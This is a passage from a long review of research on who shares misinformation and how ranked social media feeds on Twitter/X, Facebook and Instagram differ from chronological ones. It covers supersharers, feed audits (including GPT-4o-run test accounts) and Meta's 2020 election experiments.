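Sharing on Twitter was even more concentrated. In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) followed 664,391 registered US voters from August to November 2020 and counted the links they posted to websites that look like news outlets but lack the editorial standards to ensure accuracy. The researchers found that 2,107 "supersharers", 0.3% of the panel, posted 80% of these links.

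The average supersharer posted 2.8 links to unreliable sites a day, compared with 0.01 for the average panel member. Among the voters, 5.2% followed at least one supersharer. For the average follower, supersharers posted about a quarter of the links to unreliable sites from all the accounts that person followed. For 11.3% of followers, supersharers were the only source of these links. These figures are based on the links available to followers, who may not have seen all of them.

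Occasional sharers like Daniel can still spread what these very active accounts post. A supersharer might post the water story, and Daniel might then pass it on to Ruth, who would never follow a stranger who posts about politics all day.

Vosoughi and colleagues found that people who spread false stories on Twitter were less active than those who spread true ones, whereas supersharers are extremely active. These findings may differ because a cascade of thousands of people will consist mostly of occasional sharers, even if a few supersharers post most of the links overall. The studies also define falsehood differently, since one rated claims and the other rated websites.

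### Age, politics and time online

Supersharers were 58 years old on average, 17 years older than the average panel member and five years older than the average person who shared links to unreliable sites less often. Of these supersharers, 59% were women and 64% were registered Republicans. Women were overrepresented only among the Republican supersharers.

Baribi-Bartov and colleagues tested whether older people share more unreliable links simply because they share more political news of every kind. They compared supersharers with the 11,199 people who had posted 80% of the panel's links to other political news, and found that supersharers were still significantly older and more likely to be women and Republicans. The number and length of supersharers' sessions did not differ significantly from those of other groups, so they did not seem to spend unusual amounts of time posting.

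The Facebook records suggest a different conclusion about age, which was linked to resharing political posts in general rather than misinformation in particular. The people who reshared misinformation had an average age of 55.3, compared with 55.2 for all political posts and 48.8 for all posts. Political leaning, however, did differ between misinformation and political posts in general. Among sharers whom Facebook's software classified as liberal or conservative, about 90% were conservative in the average misinformation tree, compared with about 63% in the average political tree.

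These are averages for whole trees, so they could hide a small group of much older people who share false posts constantly. Among false posts, those with older sharers also tended to form larger trees, even after the researchers controlled for politics and the type of account that posted first.

Earlier work on Facebook found a strong link among individuals between age and sharing fake news. *Less than you think* (Guess, Nagler and Tucker, 2019) matched survey answers from about 1,200 Americans to their Facebook posts from around the 2016 election. Only 8.5% had shared any link to a fake news site. People over 65 had shared nearly seven times as many of these links, on average, as the youngest adults, and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology, education and how much people posted. But because so few people had shared any, a handful of very active older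 people could have raised their group's average a lot.

The effect of people's politics on what they share is also hard to separate from the effect of what was available to share. Most of the fake news sites in the 2016 study favoured Donald Trump, and claims of election fraud spread among Trump's supporters after the 2020 vote. Conservatives might have shared more false stories because they were less careful, or because more of the false stories in circulation matched their views. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart using records of who shared what.

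### Technical skill

Guess, Nagler and Tucker suggested that many older Americans might lack the digital skills to judge what they see online. They also suggested that memory declines with age, which can make a repeated falsehood seem familiar and therefore true. They could not test either idea with their data, and age alone is a poor measure of digital skill.

Baribi-Bartov and colleagues contrast supersharers with the stereotype of young, male hackers who manipulate social media. They found little sign that supersharers used special tools. At most 7.1% of supersharers appeared to be automated accounts, and three-quarters of the average supersharer's tweets were retweets, compared with a third for the panel. The simplest explanation is that supersharers pressed the retweet button repeatedly, which takes almost no technical skill.

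This supports one part of the common claim, because people can spread a great deal of misinformation without being "tech-savvy". The study did not measure supersharers' technical skill, so it does not show that they lack it. People in their neighbourhoods averaged 0.3 fewer years of education than people in the wider panel's neighbourhoods, but that difference is too small to infer much from about anyone's ability with computers.

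Baribi-Bartov and colleagues built the panel by matching voter records to Twitter accounts by full name and location, so someone running 50 accounts under invented names would be unlikely to appear in it, however much they posted. The 80% figure is therefore a share of what identifiable voters posted, and doesn't measure how much skilled operators with anonymous accounts contributed.

Surveys can measure digital skill directly. In *Digital literacy is associated with more discerning accuracy judgments but not sharing intentions*, Sirlin, Epstein and colleagues (2021) showed true and false headlines to 1,341 Americans. Some judged whether the headlines were accurate, and others said whether they would share them. The researchers measured skill by how familiar people were with internet terms and whether they knew how Facebook decides which stories to show.

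In this survey, people who scored higher on either measure were better at telling true headlines from false ones, but neither measure reliably predicted whether they would choose true headlines over false ones to share. People may share a story because it is funny or supports their side, without thinking much about whether it is true. What they say they would share in a survey may also differ from what they share on Facebook, where their friends can see it.

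Many Facebook users did not know how their feeds worked. When Eslami and colleagues (2015) interviewed 40 users for *"I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]"*, 62.5% did not know that Facebook selected which posts they saw. Some had concluded that friends whose posts never appeared were avoiding them. In a larger Pew Research Center survey in 2018, 53% of US adults who used Facebook said they did not understand why some posts appeared in their feed and others did not. Among users aged 50 and over, 38% said they had a good understanding, compared with 59% of those under 30.

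Both surveys are old, and people have heard a lot about "the algorithm" since then. Understanding the feed might not protect someone anyway. Ruth could know exactly why Facebook showed her the water story and still believe it because it came from her brother.

Neither the headline survey nor the sharing records can show whether less skilled people see more misinformation. Survey participants saw preselected headlines, and the Facebook records count views but don't measure viewers' skill. A study that measured both exposure and skill would also have to account for people's friends, because a highly skilled person with 20 relatives who reshare everything could see more false posts than a beginner with none.

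Ugander suggested teaching people digital literacy and civics to make false news less infectious, but neither of the studies Ugander discussed tested this. If skill affects belief more than sharing, as the headline survey suggests, such lessons might help people like Ruth judge the water story but do little to stop people like Daniel from passing it on.

### Social media use and false beliefs

Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, tested whether people who used social media more got worse at telling true claims from false ones, as might be expected if feeds were misleading large numbers of people. The study used two large panels of Americans, one during the 2020 election and the other during the COVID-19 pandemic. Both combined repeated surveys with tracking of what people did online, so the study did not rely only on people's memory of how much they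 used each platform.

Garrett's analysis compares different people, for example to see whether heavy Facebook users are worse at judging claims than light users. It also follows the same people over time to see whether their judgement gets worse in periods when they use Facebook more. Following the same people gives stronger evidence because a person's education and upbringing stay the same from one survey to the next. Garrett found that using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a statistically significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones.

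This is good evidence against a large effect on the average user, though it doesn't prove the effect is zero. Tracking the same people over time does not rule out every other cause. Someone might use Twitter more during a week of alarming news, for example, and the news itself could affect what they believe. The study also measured the use of whole platforms, where people see accurate reports and corrections as well as falsehoods, so it can't show what a particular false post did to its readers or whether a chronological feed would have left them better informed.

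An average can also hide harm to a small group. If heavy exposure to false stories made one user in 20 much worse at judging claims and left everyone else unchanged, the average effect would be only a twentieth of the effect on that group, and a survey could easily miss it. This matters because exposure to misinformation is so uneven. On Twitter in 2020, about one registered voter in 20 followed a supersharer.

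## Audits comparing ranked feeds with chronological ones

Sharing records show what people passed on under the ranking the platform used at the time. To find out what the ranking added, researchers need to know what the same people would have seen without it. In an audit, they collect posts from an account's ranked feed and from a baseline, such as the account's chronological feed at about the same time, and rate both sets in the same way. A user follows the same accounts in both feeds, so her choice of accounts can't directly explain a difference between them.

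Researchers can audit the feeds of volunteers or of test accounts they run, known as sock puppets. Volunteers have real habits and histories, but researchers can't change a volunteer's age to see whether the feed responds. They can do this with a sock puppet, although its behaviour is artificial and its settings may affect the results. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), in *Auditing the audits*, used a simulated platform to examine two of these settings, how many accounts a sock puppet follows and how long its sessions last. Most audits that use a chronological baseline are of Twitter, now X.

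### Anger and hostility in real timelines

Milli and colleagues collected the ranked and chronological timelines of their 806 American participants between February 11 and 27, 2023. A Chrome extension recorded each ranked timeline and covered the page so participants couldn't read the tweets early. The participants then rated ten tweets from each timeline, mixed together.

Among the political tweets in the ranked timeline, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological timeline. Both shares were about 1.2 times as high in the ranked timeline, so ranking added to the anger and hostility, but most of it would have been there without ranking.

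The table gives the main differences in units of standard deviation, based on how much the ratings varied in the chronological timeline. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.12 |
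| Hostility towards the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline, but the last two rows show that participants liked its selection only slightly better overall and liked its political tweets less. Time spent was therefore a poor guide to what people said they wanted, at least for politics.

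Tweets from participants' political opponents made up 16% of the political tweets in the ranked timeline, compared with 11% in the chronological one. The share from participants' own side barely changed.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline that ranked tweets by participants' stated preferences. Each tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want it. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new timeline, with ties broken at random. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranked timeline and made readers happier.

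This improvement had a drawback. The drop in partisan tweets came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side. Readers saw less hostility towards their own side but about as much towards the other side. The researchers also found no significant difference from Twitter's ranking in how the tweets made readers feel about either side. Ruth's feed would be more pleasant partly because she would see fewer attacks on her own side, while attacks on the other side would remain.

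A small change to the rule avoided much of this. When tweets had the same score, the researchers chose those without hostility, which greatly reduced hostile content without giving readers more from their own side. With only three possible scores for about 20 tweets, ties must have been common, so the tie-breaking rule had a lot of influence. A real platform could choose from far more tweets, including civil ones from the other side, which were rare in this pool. The simulation can't show whether people would use such a feed as often.

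### Test accounts after the 2024 election

For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, researchers ran 1,120 accounts on X from November 5 to 28, 2024. The language model GPT-4o controlled each account, playing one of 14 invented people with different politics and backgrounds, and chose whom to follow from X's suggestions. Each account then had eight sessions a day, half on the ranked feed and half on the chronological one. In these sessions, the model could like a post, follow its author, open the replies or ignore it.

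The researchers used software to identify toxic (abusive) posts and a language model to label the other kinds. A post counted as "polarizing" only if it set social groups against each other in moral terms, so merely mentioning politics was not enough. The For You shares below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Kind of post | Following | For You | Change, all accounts | Change, left-leaning accounts | Change, right-leaning accounts |
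|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |

\* Not statistically significant.

The 39.2% relative increase in toxic posts amounts to only one or two more in every hundred. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.4% to 69.7%. The estimate for polarizing posts is more precise, at four or five more in every hundred.

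These results agree with Milli and colleagues' finding that ranking increased hostility, even though the two teams used different kinds of accounts and collected their data more than a year and a half apart. But the accounts in the later audit were all new and were encouraged to react to at least one post in five. X may have treated them differently from established users who mostly scroll. The weeks after a presidential election are also an unusual time to measure political content.

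The researchers controlled the accounts, so they could change the age, gender or location given to X while keeping the accounts' behaviour the same. These changes had little consistent effect on average, though the effects differed between the invented people.

An earlier study by Twitter itself, published in 2022, also found that ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources. It predates Musk's purchase of the company, so it is weak evidence about how X behaves now.

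### Replies to posts that clash with users' values

A feed can also show people posts that conflict with what they care about, even if the posts express no anger. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) measured this on X in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They recruited 715 active users in the United States in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Participants completed a survey on 19 values and installed a browser extension that collected both of their feeds. The researchers scored the values expressed in the posts.

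Posts from the accounts people followed mostly matched their values, but the posts that X's algorithm was more likely to promote tended to clash with those values. In an article republished by Stuff, the researchers attribute this mainly to replies. The posts people liked mostly fitted their values, but people often replied to posts that did not. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but X gave them much more weight than likes. If Ruth replied to the water story to correct it, X could respond by showing her more posts like it.

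Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes the finding more broadly, saying users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The researchers' own account does not support this for likes, which were far more common than replies.

The posts that X promoted clashed with Democrats' values more than four times as much as with Republicans'. In their article, the researchers attribute this gap to Democrats objecting more strongly to the posts they reply to. Epstein was less certain when speaking to 404 Media, and said that X might have more right-wing content or that Democrats might respond more often to posts they disagree with.

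Another possible cause is the set of values X promoted. X was most likely to promote posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and most likely to demote posts about caring for others and protecting nature. Showing everyone more of the first kind of post would probably conflict more with Democrats' values, even if they never replied to anything. The AI-run accounts provide some support for this, because X showed the left-leaning ones more right-leaning posts even though they could not write replies. But X's model could have predicted replies from the behaviour of similar users, so this evidence doesn't rule out the researchers' explanation.

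The study was observational, and the best way to test the role of replies would be to change their weight and measure the effect. Nikita Bier, by then X's former head of product, described a similar change at the company in a post on X that 404 Media quotes. He said that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" (posts designed to provoke anger), and that giving more weight to replies to friends' posts had reduced it by an order of magnitude. This supports the researchers' explanation, but Bier did not say how X had measured ragebait.

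X could instead rank posts directly by users' values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), researchers let people choose which values their feeds should favour and used a language model to score the posts. The resulting order was uncorrelated with X's engagement-based order. Epstein warned that such a feed could become an echo chamber. Milli and colleagues found a similar problem when they ranked posts by stated preference.

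### Low-credibility sources

The evidence that ranking amplifies misinformation is weaker than the evidence that it amplifies hostility. *Evaluating Twitter's algorithmic amplification of low-credibility content* (Corsi, 2024) reports the largest published figures for misinformation but does not compare a ranked feed with a chronological one.

Corsi collected about 2.7 million tweets on COVID-19 and climate change over two weeks in January 2023, when Twitter had begun to release view counts for tweets. The study compared tweets linking to websites with low credibility ratings with tweets linking to highly rated ones. Corsi sorted the tweets into 16 groups by their engagement and their authors' follower counts, then drew balanced samples from these groups. Among tweets about COVID-19, those linking to low-rated sites had on average 19.2% more views than those linking to highly rated sites.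 Among tweets about climate change, the difference was 95.8%.

Most of the difference came from tweets in the top group for both engagement and followers. That group could include accounts of very different sizes, so the low-credibility tweets may simply have come from larger accounts. The difference was also much wider among accounts with the old verification badge, which Twitter used to give to prominent users.

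Comparing tweets with similar engagement creates another difficulty. Suppose two tweets each have 100 likes, but one has 10,000 views and the other 20,000. By Corsi's measure, Twitter has amplified the second tweet more. But people who saw it were half as likely to like it, so it may have needed more views to reach 100 likes because it was less appealing or because its audience reads without reacting. Researchers can't tell from view counts alone whether this explains the difference or the ranking favours unreliable sources.

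*The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) provides a more direct test, using accounts that saw both feeds during the 2022 US midterm elections. For left-leaning and neutral accounts, low-quality sites made up a larger share of the links in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. The researchers found no evidence of a difference for right-leaning accounts.

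The ranked feed also showed fewer links overall, which complicates the result. In a hypothetical example, 200 of every 1,000 tweets in the chronological feed contain a link, and 10 of those links lead to low-quality sites. In the ranked feed, 80 of every 1,000 tweets contain a link, and 6 of those links lead to low-quality sites. The low-quality share of links is higher in the ranked feed, at 7.5% rather than 5%, but the user sees fewer low-quality links in total. The two measures could therefore support opposite conclusions about whether ranking spreads misinformation.

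Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, also found that the ranked timeline showed less news, but of higher quality. In a 2023 experiment on X, the ranked feed showed fewer posts from traditional news outlets and more from conservatives and activists, according to Nature Asia. A feed with fewer posts from news outlets does not necessarily contain more false claims, since activists' posts can be accurate.

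Science Feedback's *An unfair (algorithmic?) advantage* tracked 195 accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram before the 2024 European Parliament elections. After adjusting for follower numbers, low-credibility accounts' posts drew more engagement or views than those of high-credibility accounts. The report had no chronological feed for comparison, so the difference could be due to ranking, more enthusiastic followers or both.

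Two direct comparisons using different methods found more hostility in ranked feeds than in chronological ones. Results for low-credibility sources conflict or depend on the user's politics, and they are based on ratings of sources rather than individual claims.

### One journalist's new Instagram account

In November 2026 the Nexus Project, a watchdog, reported that Instagram's algorithm was promoting antisemitic content. Meta responded that the report contained "both factual inaccuracies and misrepresentations" and that antisemitic content had no place on its platforms. Harrison Dupré then tested Instagram with a new account (*I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account, Searched for Some Innocuous Terms*, 2026).

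Harrison Dupré searched for terms such as "synagogue", "rabbi" and "Judaism". The results mixed posts about Jewish culture with hateful memes and conspiracy theories. Harrison Dupré tapped on some of the antisemitic posts and scrolled through accounts that shared them, but did not like, share or follow anything. Antisemitic conspiracy theories appeared in the home feed within 20 minutes and filled it within an hour. When Harrison Dupré then repeated the searches, almost all the results were bigoted or conspiratorial.

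This is good evidence that Instagram's safeguards can fail and that its recommendations can fill a feed with hateful posts even when the user has no friends on the platform and follows nobody. However, one account cannot show how often this happens, and Meta objected that an account created to engage with certain content does not represent any "genuine, legitimate use case". This objection is fair for any estimate of what typical users see, but it does not explain why Instagram kept recommending posts that Meta says it prohibits.

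The test also can't show which action changed the feed. Harrison Dupré emphasizes the neutral searches, but the taps and the time spent on hateful accounts may have mattered more. To find out, a researcher could set up several hundred new accounts and divide them at random into four groups. One group would only search, another would search and tap on antisemitic posts, a third would search and tap on posts about Jewish culture, and a fourth would neither search nor tap. If only the second group's feeds filled with hateful posts, the searches alone would not be responsible.

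A new account that follows nobody has an empty chronological feed, so auditors would have to compare its ranked feed with those of other new accounts instead.

### What the samples leave out

Milli et al. and Epstein et al. both used browser extensions, and the AI-run accounts also viewed X through a browser. These methods miss what people see in the phone app. They also exclude people who never use X on a computer or who don't want researchers to record their feeds. Milli et al.'s participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

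The results also go out of date quickly. All the X data described here date from 2022 to 2024, before X rebuilt its ranking model and reduced the weight on replies. The ranking may no longer amplify anger or polarizing posts by the same amount. A company can also change its ranking during an audit without telling the researchers, so later audits need to repeat the same measurements to show whether a feed has improved.

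The choice of baseline can affect the results even when researchers use the platform's own chronological feed. A newest-first feed favours accounts that post constantly, so part of any difference may come from the ranked feed showing fewer of their posts, regardless of how it treats hostile posts. A random sample of the day's posts from followed accounts would be a useful second baseline because it would not depend on when someone opened the feed.

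### Followed accounts and strangers

Most of these audits can't separate X's reordering of followed accounts' posts from its addition of strangers' posts. Suppose 8% of posts in a chronological feed are hostile, and half the posts in the ranked feed come from strangers. The table shows two ways of reaching 12%:

| | Hostile share, followed accounts | Hostile share, strangers | Hostile share, whole ranked feed |
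|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 10% | 14% | 12% |
| Case B | 8% | 16% | 12% |

Amplification is 1.5 in both cases. In case A, the ranking has picked out more hostile posts from the accounts Ruth follows. In case B, the whole increase comes from strangers. Removing recommendations would solve the problem in case B but only part of it in case A. Researchers could tell the cases apart by reporting results separately for followed accounts and strangers, which requires only a list of the accounts each participant follows.

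Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, studied strangers' posts separately. They ran 120 accounts on X for about six weeks around the 2024 election and collected more than 9 million tweets. The accounts were split into four equal groups, which followed left-leaning news outlets and politicians, right-leaning ones, a balanced mix, or nobody. None of the accounts reacted to posts. Among the accounts that followed someone, strangers supplied between 56% and 62% of the feed on average.

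Strangers' posts have no chronological baseline because users don't follow the people who wrote them, so Ye and colleagues used the balanced accounts for comparison. Left-leaning accounts saw more of left-leaning strangers and less of right-leaning ones, and right-leaning accounts saw the reverse. On average, the amplified strangers appeared 36.8% more for left-leaning accounts and 30.3% more for right-leaning ones. These figures measure how recommendations depend on whom a person follows, not how a ranked feed differs from an unranked one.

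The accounts that followed nobody show what X recommends when it has little data about a user. Among the 20 accounts X recommended to them most, right-leaning accounts received 30.2% of the exposure and left-leaning accounts 12.9%. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* cites Ye and colleagues alongside Corsi on low-credibility and political content, but Ye and colleagues measured political leaning, not the reliability of sources.

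Evidence about followed accounts comes mainly from the chronological feeds. In the audit with AI-run accounts, 14% of posts in the Following feed were polarizing, compared with 18.5% in For You. Polarizing posts were therefore already common among the accounts that the AI-run accounts followed, although X had suggested those accounts. Epstein and colleagues' participants had chosen which accounts to follow, and those accounts' posts mostly fitted the participants' values.

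None of these comparisons treats friends and relatives as a separate group. The test accounts had no friends or relatives, and an audit of Ruth's feed would count a repost by Daniel and a repost by a senator she follows in the same category, as posts from followed accounts.

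## Experiments run inside Facebook and Instagram

An audit compares feeds without changing what anyone sees. To find out how a feed affects its readers, researchers have to give a different feed to randomly chosen people and compare them with people who keep the usual one. Random assignment should make the two groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a later difference between them is probably due to the feed. Only a platform can assign feeds this way inside its own app. Meta did so around the 2020 US presidential election, in the same project with outside academics that produced the Facebook sharing records.

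### How the project worked

Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic team. They chose 15 more researchers to join them, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) explains that the academics proposed the questions and designs, and that Meta agreed to reject these only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons. As with the sharing records, the lead academics had the final say. They registered their analysis plans before they had the data, so they couldn't pick the most striking outcomes afterwards.

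Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who observed the project throughout, judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy in an article for the journal Science. But he called the arrangement "independence by permission", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. He also thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the academics' independence. His criticism gives more reason to ask which experiments were left out than to doubt the results.

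In August and September 2020, 14.6 million Facebook users saw an invitation at the top of their feeds, and 193,880 of them (1.3%) agreed to take part. Researchers then divided these volunteers among several experiments. In one, described in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), the change to participants' feeds lasted from September 24 to December 23. Participants answered two surveys before the change and up to three during it. They did not know which group they were in.

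Volunteers who kept the normal feed spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly user. To estimate effects on attitudes among users in general, the researchers gave more weight to participants who resembled the types of users underrepresented in the sample. Only one in 77 people accepted the invitation to take part, and weighting can correct for the traits that researchers measured but not for other traits that led people to accept.

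### Three months without reshares

Guess and colleagues tested the social route directly in an experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users. For some of them, chosen at random, they removed every reshare from the feed, whether it came from a friend, a Page or a group. They report that reshares made up more than a quarter of the posts people saw, so this was a large change. Without reshares, Ruth would still see her brother's own photographs and opinions, but she would see the water story only if she followed the Page behind it or if somebody copied it into a new post.

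Friends' share of the feed fell by 10 percentage points, while groups' share rose by 8 points and Pages' share by 2. Much of what friends had contributed therefore came originally from other people.

People whose feeds had no reshares saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. They clicked and reacted less overall, and clicked less on partisan news. They spent about 5% less time on Facebook than the group with the normal feed, and did not move to other platforms in significant numbers. Iyer reports that the share of content from untrustworthy sources fell from 6.2% to 2.5%. The direction of this change is more reliable than its size, because the starting figure looks too high. In the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, sources that repeatedly posted misinformation supplied only 0.76% of what people with the normal feed saw.

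News knowledge also fell among participants without reshares. The project measured this by asking people to tell real recent events from plausible ones that had not happened. Guess told Princeton SPIA that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so reshares leave people better informed on balance.

This is compatible with the finding by Facebook staff that misinformation was unusually common among reshares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reshares bring Ruth 20 reliable news stories and four unreliable ones in a month, while the rest of her feed brings 30 reliable and two unreliable. Reshared news is then much more likely to be unreliable than her other news (17% compared with 6%), but removing it would also remove five reliable stories for every unreliable one.

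The fall in news knowledge was clear among the participants but less certain for Facebook users in general. Heavy users may lose more when reshares disappear because they see more of them. Weighting also makes an estimate less precise, since a few participants count for many people. Wagner, quoted in Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), says that removing reshares "reduced political knowledge". The evidence for the wider population is weaker than this suggests, and the researchers detected no change in what people knew about the election.

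Removing inflammatory reshares did not measurably reduce polarization, either in feelings about the parties or in views on issues, though the researchers had expected that it might. It also did not significantly change how accurate people thought various factual claims were, how much they trusted the media, whether they considered the election legitimate or whether they supported political violence.

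Reshares carried a lot of political news to people, some of it unreliable, but three months without them did not noticeably change people's political beliefs. The experiment can't show what would happen if Facebook removed only reshares of false posts, because the good and bad effects of reshared news could have partly cancelled each other out.

Another experiment in the project gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. Researchers paid people to leave Facebook for the six weeks before the election and compared them with people paid to leave for only one week. According to Iyer, news knowledge fell by 0.098 standard deviations among those who left for longer. Their ability to tell true statements from circulating misinformation rose by 0.042 standard deviations, and their affective polarization fell by 0.031, with a 95% confidence interval for the fall from almost zero to 0.062.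 Neither of these two changes was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested. People may have been learning both real news and some falsehoods from Facebook, with both effects small.

### Newest posts first

Guess also led an experiment that gave some users a chronological feed, with about 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Users with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and more on TikTok and YouTube. They also liked, commented and reshared less. Iyer puts the drop in time at 73%, but this is probably an error, because the same primer gives 73% as how much more time the comparison group spent than the average user.

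According to Princeton SPIA, political and untrustworthy content increased on both platforms. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil posts fell by almost half.

Compared with the chronological feed, Facebook's ranking amplified uncivil content by a factor of nearly 2 but reduced content from untrustworthy sources to less than 0.6 times its level there. The increase in incivility fits the audits of Twitter and X, which found more hostility in ranked feeds. However, only about 3% of what people saw in Facebook's normal feed counted as uncivil.

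The first figure seems to count against the claim that ranking spreads misinformation. One likely explanation is that a newest-first feed favors sources that post constantly and doesn't apply Facebook's penalties for repeated false posts. If so, ranking by predicted engagement could have increased the reach of sources that repeatedly post false content, while the penalties reduced it by more. The experiment replaced the whole ranking system at once, so it can't separate these two effects.

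Despite these changes to their feeds, people with the chronological feed did not differ significantly from the others in affective polarization, views on issues, political knowledge or turnout.

### Fewer posts from people on the same side

A chronological feed barely changes whose politics a person encounters, because the user still follows the same accounts. Nyhan and colleagues instead lowered the ranking of everything from friends, Pages and groups that leaned the same way as the user, including posts unrelated to politics. They did this for part of a sample of 23,377 Facebook users, relying on Facebook's software to estimate each person's politics. The table shows how far each of the three experiments shifted the average feed. "Like-minded" sources lean the same way as the user and "cross-cutting" ones lean the opposite way.

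| Feed | Like-minded sources | Cross-cutting sources |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.7% | 20.7% |
| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% |
| Like-minded sources lowered | 36.2% | 27.9% |

In the last of these groups, people saw about 92 posts a day from like-minded sources instead of 143. More of the replacement posts came from sources with no clear leaning than from the other side. People also saw slightly less incivility, and content from repeat sources of misinformation fell from 0.76% to 0.55% of what they saw. But they were more likely than people with the normal feed to react to the like-minded posts they did see.

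None of the eight main attitude measures, which included affective polarization and belief in false claims, changed significantly. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction. If ratings of the other party had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, that would rule out an average change of 3 points or more, but not a change of 1 point. The effects also did not vary significantly with digital literacy, so there is no evidence from this experiment that this part of the feed influenced the opinions of less skilled users more.

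One reason for the null result may be that feeds contained little politics to remove. For the median Facebook user in 2020, political posts made up 6.9% of the feed and news 6.7%. People also hear about politics from television and each other.

### Fewer posts from untrustworthy sources

Another experiment from the same three months of 2020 was not published until July 2026. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) removed posts from sources that had repeatedly published misinformation, and cut exposure to them through the feed by about 70%. More than 15,000 users took part. A source counted as untrustworthy after two strikes from Meta based on fact-checkers' ratings, according to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026). The experiment had no measurable effect on ten outcomes per platform, including belief in false claims, polarization and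 trust in the media. The same was true for people who had seen the most content from these sources, although the estimates for them are less precise.

Meta paid for recruitment, data collection and participants' fees, but could not block publication. Twelve of the 30 authors are current or former Meta employees, as the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu notes in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026).

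The change was smaller than a 70% drop sounds. Average views of untrustworthy sources on Facebook fell from 5.6 a day to 2.6, or by 54%. (The 70% covers only views in the feed, so the daily averages may include views elsewhere on the platform.) People saw about 250 posts a day, so the treatment removed roughly one post in 80. Such a small change was unlikely to affect beliefs unless those few posts were unusually persuasive.

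Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues also measured exposure across all active US adults on both platforms. Untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram. But 23% of Facebook users received about 80% of the content from these sources. For the most exposed 2.5%, it made up at least 14% of what they saw. AdNews reports that most of this exposure came from sources people had chosen to follow, and less from reshares or recommendations. The typical reader of an untrustworthy Page was therefore a follower like Daniel rather than someone like Ruth, who received its posts through a relative.

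This counts against the claim about friends and family, but only for one kind of misinformation. On Facebook, the study covered Pages, groups and websites, but not individuals. By the same two-strike definition, such sources posted only about one in seven of the widely reshared false posts in the Facebook sharing records. Removing only those sources would have left the other false posts in circulation, including the kind that spreads from friend to friend.

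Rizoiu argues more broadly that "exposure was rare" means only that exposure to *detected* repeat offenders was rare. Fact-checkers published only about 300 US fact-checks in January 2020, although Meta's software then matched such verdicts to far more posts. Rizoiu cites an estimate that, among posts about COVID-19 vaccines, unflagged misleading material had 46 times the total impact of the material fact-checkers flagged. Deceptive networks can also replace their accounts before the accounts collect two strikes.

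The exposure figures are also a poor guide to Facebook today. In April 2025, Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States, along with the strikes that the experiment relied on. The researchers warn that exposure to such content could increase considerably without the strikes.

### The emergency measures of 2020

When the first papers appeared in 2023, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that they added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarization. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* reports that academics who produced the studies disagreed with the company's presentation. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, published in 2026, also reports null results for political advertisements. Critics have given several reasons why such experiments could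 miss a real effect.

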